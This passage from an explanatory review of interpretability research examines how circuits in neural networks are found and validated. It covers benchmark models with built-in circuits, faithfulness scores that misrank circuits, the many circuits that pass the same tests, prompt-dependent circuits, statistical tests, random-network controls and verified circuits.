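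They then scored several search methods by how well each separated the circuit's edges from the rest. ACDC did significantly better than EAP and two versions of subnetwork probing, an early mask-learning method. About 74% of the time, a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than one from the version that masks whole components. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly, but 16 models are too few to show that they are equally good.

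These results differ from those on hand-found circuits, where EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly from being trained to perfection, and suggest that this hurt EAP. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how they made the models.

To check realism, InterpBench also compares its models with transformers trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. In the one InterpBench model whose weights were examined, their distribution was much closer to that of the ordinary model than the compiled model's was. When the parts that ACDC rejected at various thresholds were removed, accuracy in the InterpBench models also tracked accuracy in the ordinary models more closely than accuracy in the compiled models did. But the ordinary models were equally small and performed only one task each, so the comparison is weak evidence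 about language models. The indirect-object model, for example, has 24 attention heads and a residual stream of 64 dimensions.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these models will not give faithful results on the most capable ones. The small gradients weaken that argument, because EAP may have failed for a reason that doesn't arise in ordinary training.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

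Known circuits can also be used to test the faithfulness score itself. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how often the worse of two circuits of the same size gets the better score. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks with hand-found circuits: indirect object, Greater-Than, Python documentation and acronyms.

For each circuit $S$ they measured two things. Faithfulness, $F(S)$, is minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on 100 prompts. Behaviour, $Q(S)$, is how often the circuit gives the model's answer on another 100 prompts. (For Greater-Than, it is how often the circuit gives a valid year.) They call a pair *misranked* if circuit $B$ behaves better than circuit $W$ but $W$ has the higher faithfulness:

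$$Q(B)>Q(W)\quad\text{but}\quad F(W)>F(B).$$

The first experiment used variants of each reference circuit instead of a search method. Each variant replaced some of the circuit's components or edges with the same number from outside it. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs among these variants and, in brackets, the average loss in behaviour in percentage points. The columns give the replacement values used to measure faithfulness.

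| Task | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, the score with zeros was no better than guessing, which would misrank about half of the pairs. In one InterpBench model, it misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the built-in circuit and a variant. The circuit it ranked higher matched the model's answers less often, by an average of 61 points.

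Geng and colleagues then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-mask method 30 times per task, each time extracting a circuit of the reference's size. They compared only circuits from the same method. The results for the four hand-studied tasks were:

| Search method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
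| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge masks | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

So even with values from real prompts, a researcher choosing between two circuits by faithfulness would pick the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In the InterpBench models, the range was 2.5% to 16.2%. Changing the metric didn't help much. On the hand-studied tasks, the share of misranked pairs was 16.4% with the logit difference, 17.6% with the difference in probability, and 18.0% with the divergence.

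Most of these mistakes were small. Each circuit ran on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a gap of 1.1 points is about three answers out of 300. Many pairs were nearly tied, and a new sample of prompts might reverse their order. These near ties also explain how EAP-IG could have the highest rate of misranking and still produce good circuits. Its indirect-object circuits matched the model's answer 98.1% of the time on average, compared with 90.5% for EAP's. In 15,948 comparisons on the hand-studied tasks, all three metrics favoured a circuit that was worse by at least five points only 144 times (0.9%).

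Part of the disagreement also arises because faithfulness compares probabilities, while behaviour compares answers. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.55 and the only alternative 0.45. A circuit that gives the right name 0.49 has a divergence of only 0.007 from the model but answers differently. One that gives it 0.95 has a divergence of 0.69 but gives the same answer. Although neither measure is wrong, the first circuit scores better on faithfulness and the second scores better on behaviour.

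Another weakness is that the measure of behaviour also comes from a patched run. Geng and colleagues got a circuit's answers by filling the excluded edges with values from other prompts. The faithfulness score in the first column uses the same kind of replacement, which gives it an advantage over the scores in the other two. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zeros and values from other prompts rank circuits very differently, but this alone doesn't establish which ranking is right. If the researchers had measured behaviour with zeros, the other score might have looked faulty instead. The built-in circuits don't fully settle the question, because Gupta and colleagues trained them with swaps from other inputs. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

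They attribute misranking to *context distortion*. Components inside a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and replacing those inputs changes what the components compute. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. Each pair had a behavioural gap of at least half a point, and the score misranked it on both sets of prompts. They then restored the original values on some of the excluded edges, choosing the receiving components at random, and measured faithfulness again. They tried up to 50 selections per pair and counted a repair only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

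They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that the score had misranked with values from other prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the receiving components was enough, typically a single component with 17 edges. So the replaced inputs do affect which circuit scores higher. It is less clear that they are the main cause of the misrankings, since 50 attempts give a close ranking many chances to flip, and we would need to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking. Restored values can also supply information that the circuit could not compute, so Geng and colleagues don't propose the procedure as a new way to score circuits.

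### How many circuits pass the same tests?

Misranking matters more because more than one circuit can score well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by testing every possible circuit in very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or. When they deleted everything outside the circuit being tested, 85 different circuits still gave the right answer on every validation example.

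They then asked what each neuron in those circuits might represent. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible pairs. It computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Both readings fit every activation, and each leads to more choices in the next layer. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

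The ambiguity remained when researchers started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. A network could compute exclusive or as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, looking for groups of neurons that behaved like an algorithm's intermediate steps under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

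Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, even though the largest circuits were left out to save time. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity for each task.

Raw counts of circuits exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues required a circuit to give the right answers, but not to match the network's output values or exclude unnecessary parts, so two circuits can count separately when they differ by one useless connection. Deleting everything outside the circuit is also a weaker test than checking many different replacement values. Still, two incompatible algorithms passing every swap is a real ambiguity, and the researchers found that preferring the sparsest circuit left more than one candidate.

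The evidence from a larger network is more limited. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and split it in two. They counted working circuits only in the second half, which has just three neurons per hidden layer, and found 3,209. Any working circuit in the first half can combine with each of these, so the full network has either no working circuits or at least 3,209. The researchers accept that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale should show why.

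*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes this kind of ambiguity to *overdetermination*, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. It recommends testing with more varied interventions, since each new kind can rule out some of the remaining circuits, and reporting every circuit that still passes instead of only the one a search happened to return.

### Do different prompts use different circuits?

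Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the copying task described earlier, varying how common the words were in the models' training data. They ran ACDC three times on each of five prompt sets (four frequency bands and one mixed set) in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

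The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands, by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. In the four larger models, rare words also gave somewhat larger circuits. A researcher comparing diagrams might conclude that a model copies rare and common words in different ways.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that every band's circuit contained, then added the edges found in only one band's circuit. If those added edges are specialised, they should help that band much more than the others. If they raise accuracy by 20 points on their own band and by 18 on the others, for example, 90% of the benefit transfers. The measured share ranged from 81.4% in the smallest model to 97.0% in the largest. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three searches. The researchers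 call this *phantom specialisation*, since the circuits look different but perform the same function.

This negative result could mean that the test is insensitive, so the researchers also tried it on six small transformers that they had trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. They confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the test detected the difference in all six models. In the Pythia models, it could still miss effects smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points of accuracy, as well as any specialisation within a component or at particular token positions.

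They also found that a common shortcut hides differences between circuits. Some studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reached a different conclusion when they varied the sentence template. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They found that circuits similarly depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

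The word-frequency study shows that low overlap alone can't establish that the model uses different mechanisms. But almost no overlap is harder to explain as noise in the search than a gap of a few points. A new template can also change which words the model has to connect and where they are, whereas replacing common words with rare ones leaves the prompt's structure alone. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would help to show whether the mechanisms differ.

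Some instability comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in the activation, whereas Wu, Tonin and Cevher multiply each gradient by the change at that step. For an activation $a$, this gives

$$\int\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,da\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\big(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}}\big)\int_0^1\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,dt,$$

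where $t$ is the fraction of the way along the path. Suppose the input $x$ moves from 0 to 1, with $a=x^2$, $b=x$ and $M=a^2+0.8b$. Patching shows that $a$ contributes 1 and $b$ contributes 0.8. EAP-IG scores $a$ at $\tfrac23$ and $b$ at 0.8, so it ranks them in the wrong order, while the corrected method scores both exactly. Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that it always ranks such separate additive branches correctly.

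To test stability in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set and compared the circuits found with each sample. The new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Greater stability is useful, but a stable method can still return the wrong circuit every time.

Faithfulness also varies between prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher find that the extreme scores come mostly from prompts where the model's own behaviour is weak, as Miller and colleagues suspected, and attribute them to the formula rather than to a failure of the circuit.

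### Statistical tests of a circuit

Repeating a search shows how much the circuit varies, but not how good a circuit has to be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes three strict tests with explicit standards:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- *Independence:* once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should carry no information about the full model's score.
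- *Minimality:* removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove an edge from each.

They applied the tests to six circuits, none in a model larger than GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
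| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which suggests that the tests can identify a correct circuit in easy cases. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits, which researchers often use to score search methods, passed none of them. The paper stresses that these circuits are still far from random, but a method that reproduces them exactly will also reproduce their faults.

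Passing these tests is weaker evidence for a circuit than it sounds. All three tests start by assuming that the circuit is good, and it passes unless the data contradict this, so passing is easier with fewer prompts. The equivalence test also ignores the size of each error, so a circuit can pass even if its score is far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest.

The paper also describes a more lenient test, which a circuit passes if it is more faithful than most random circuits. This test is easy to pass. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit was more faithful than all 100.

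### Random networks as controls

A random circuit in a trained model is one possible control, and a whole network with random weights is another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper gives a similar example from neural networks, in which a probe trained on a BERT model with random weights could partly predict whether film reviews were positive.

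The paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on random networks with the same architecture. The trained model's result is evidence of a learned mechanism only if it clearly exceeds the results from the random networks. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. In the paper's tests on probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects considerably smaller.

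Circuits need the same check against random networks, because a circuit can faithfully reproduce a random network's behaviour too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier studies in which circuit searches and causal abstraction produced explanations of random networks. The check works at any model size and requires no training, but each random network needs its own search, which is slow with methods such as ACDC. If several circuits in a trained model all score far above those from random networks, the check doesn't show which one is right.

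### Circuits with proofs

All of these tests use a finite set of prompts and replacement values, so a circuit could fail on the next one. Hadad and colleagues prove that certain circuits can't fail anywhere within a stated range. A circuit is *input-robust* around an input $x$ if

$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x,$$

where $f_C$ and $f_G$ are the outputs of the circuit and the full network. It is *patching-robust* if its output on $x$ stays within $\delta$ of the network's for every set of values that the excluded parts can take as the input varies over a given region.

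Testing a circuit on sampled inputs can miss differences that a proof would account for. Suppose that for inputs between 0 and 1 the network computes $x+5\max(0,x-0.9)$ and the circuit computes $x$. Their outputs match at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A verifier bounds the difference over the whole range: $x-0.9$ is at most 0.1, so the outputs can differ by up to 0.5. Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and use existing verification software to compute such a bound.

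Verification and ordinary sampling were compared on four image datasets, with both methods removing one part at a time. The circuits from sampling were input-robust in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, and those from verification were input-robust in all cases. On handwritten digits, verified circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for sampling, and took about ten minutes each to find instead of a third of a second. Proving patching robustness took an average of 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Circuits found with zeros or averages were patching-robust in only 33% to 63% of cases.

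Robustness can also make it easier to prove that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Under certain conditions on the range of inputs and replacement values, adding parts to a robust circuit never breaks it. A single pass that tries removing each part in turn then produces a circuit that would break if any group of parts were removed. To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues search for *blocking sets*, groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. If $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ are blocking sets, the smallest candidate is $b$ alone. If the verifier confirms that $b$ works, no working circuit can be smaller.

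All of this evidence comes from small image networks, and verification software can't yet handle the largest models. The proofs also cover only a circuit's size and its agreement with the network, not whether it is the only such circuit. In the earlier example with six components joined by exclusive or, the first component alone gives the right output on every input. The second and fourth together also do, although neither does alone.
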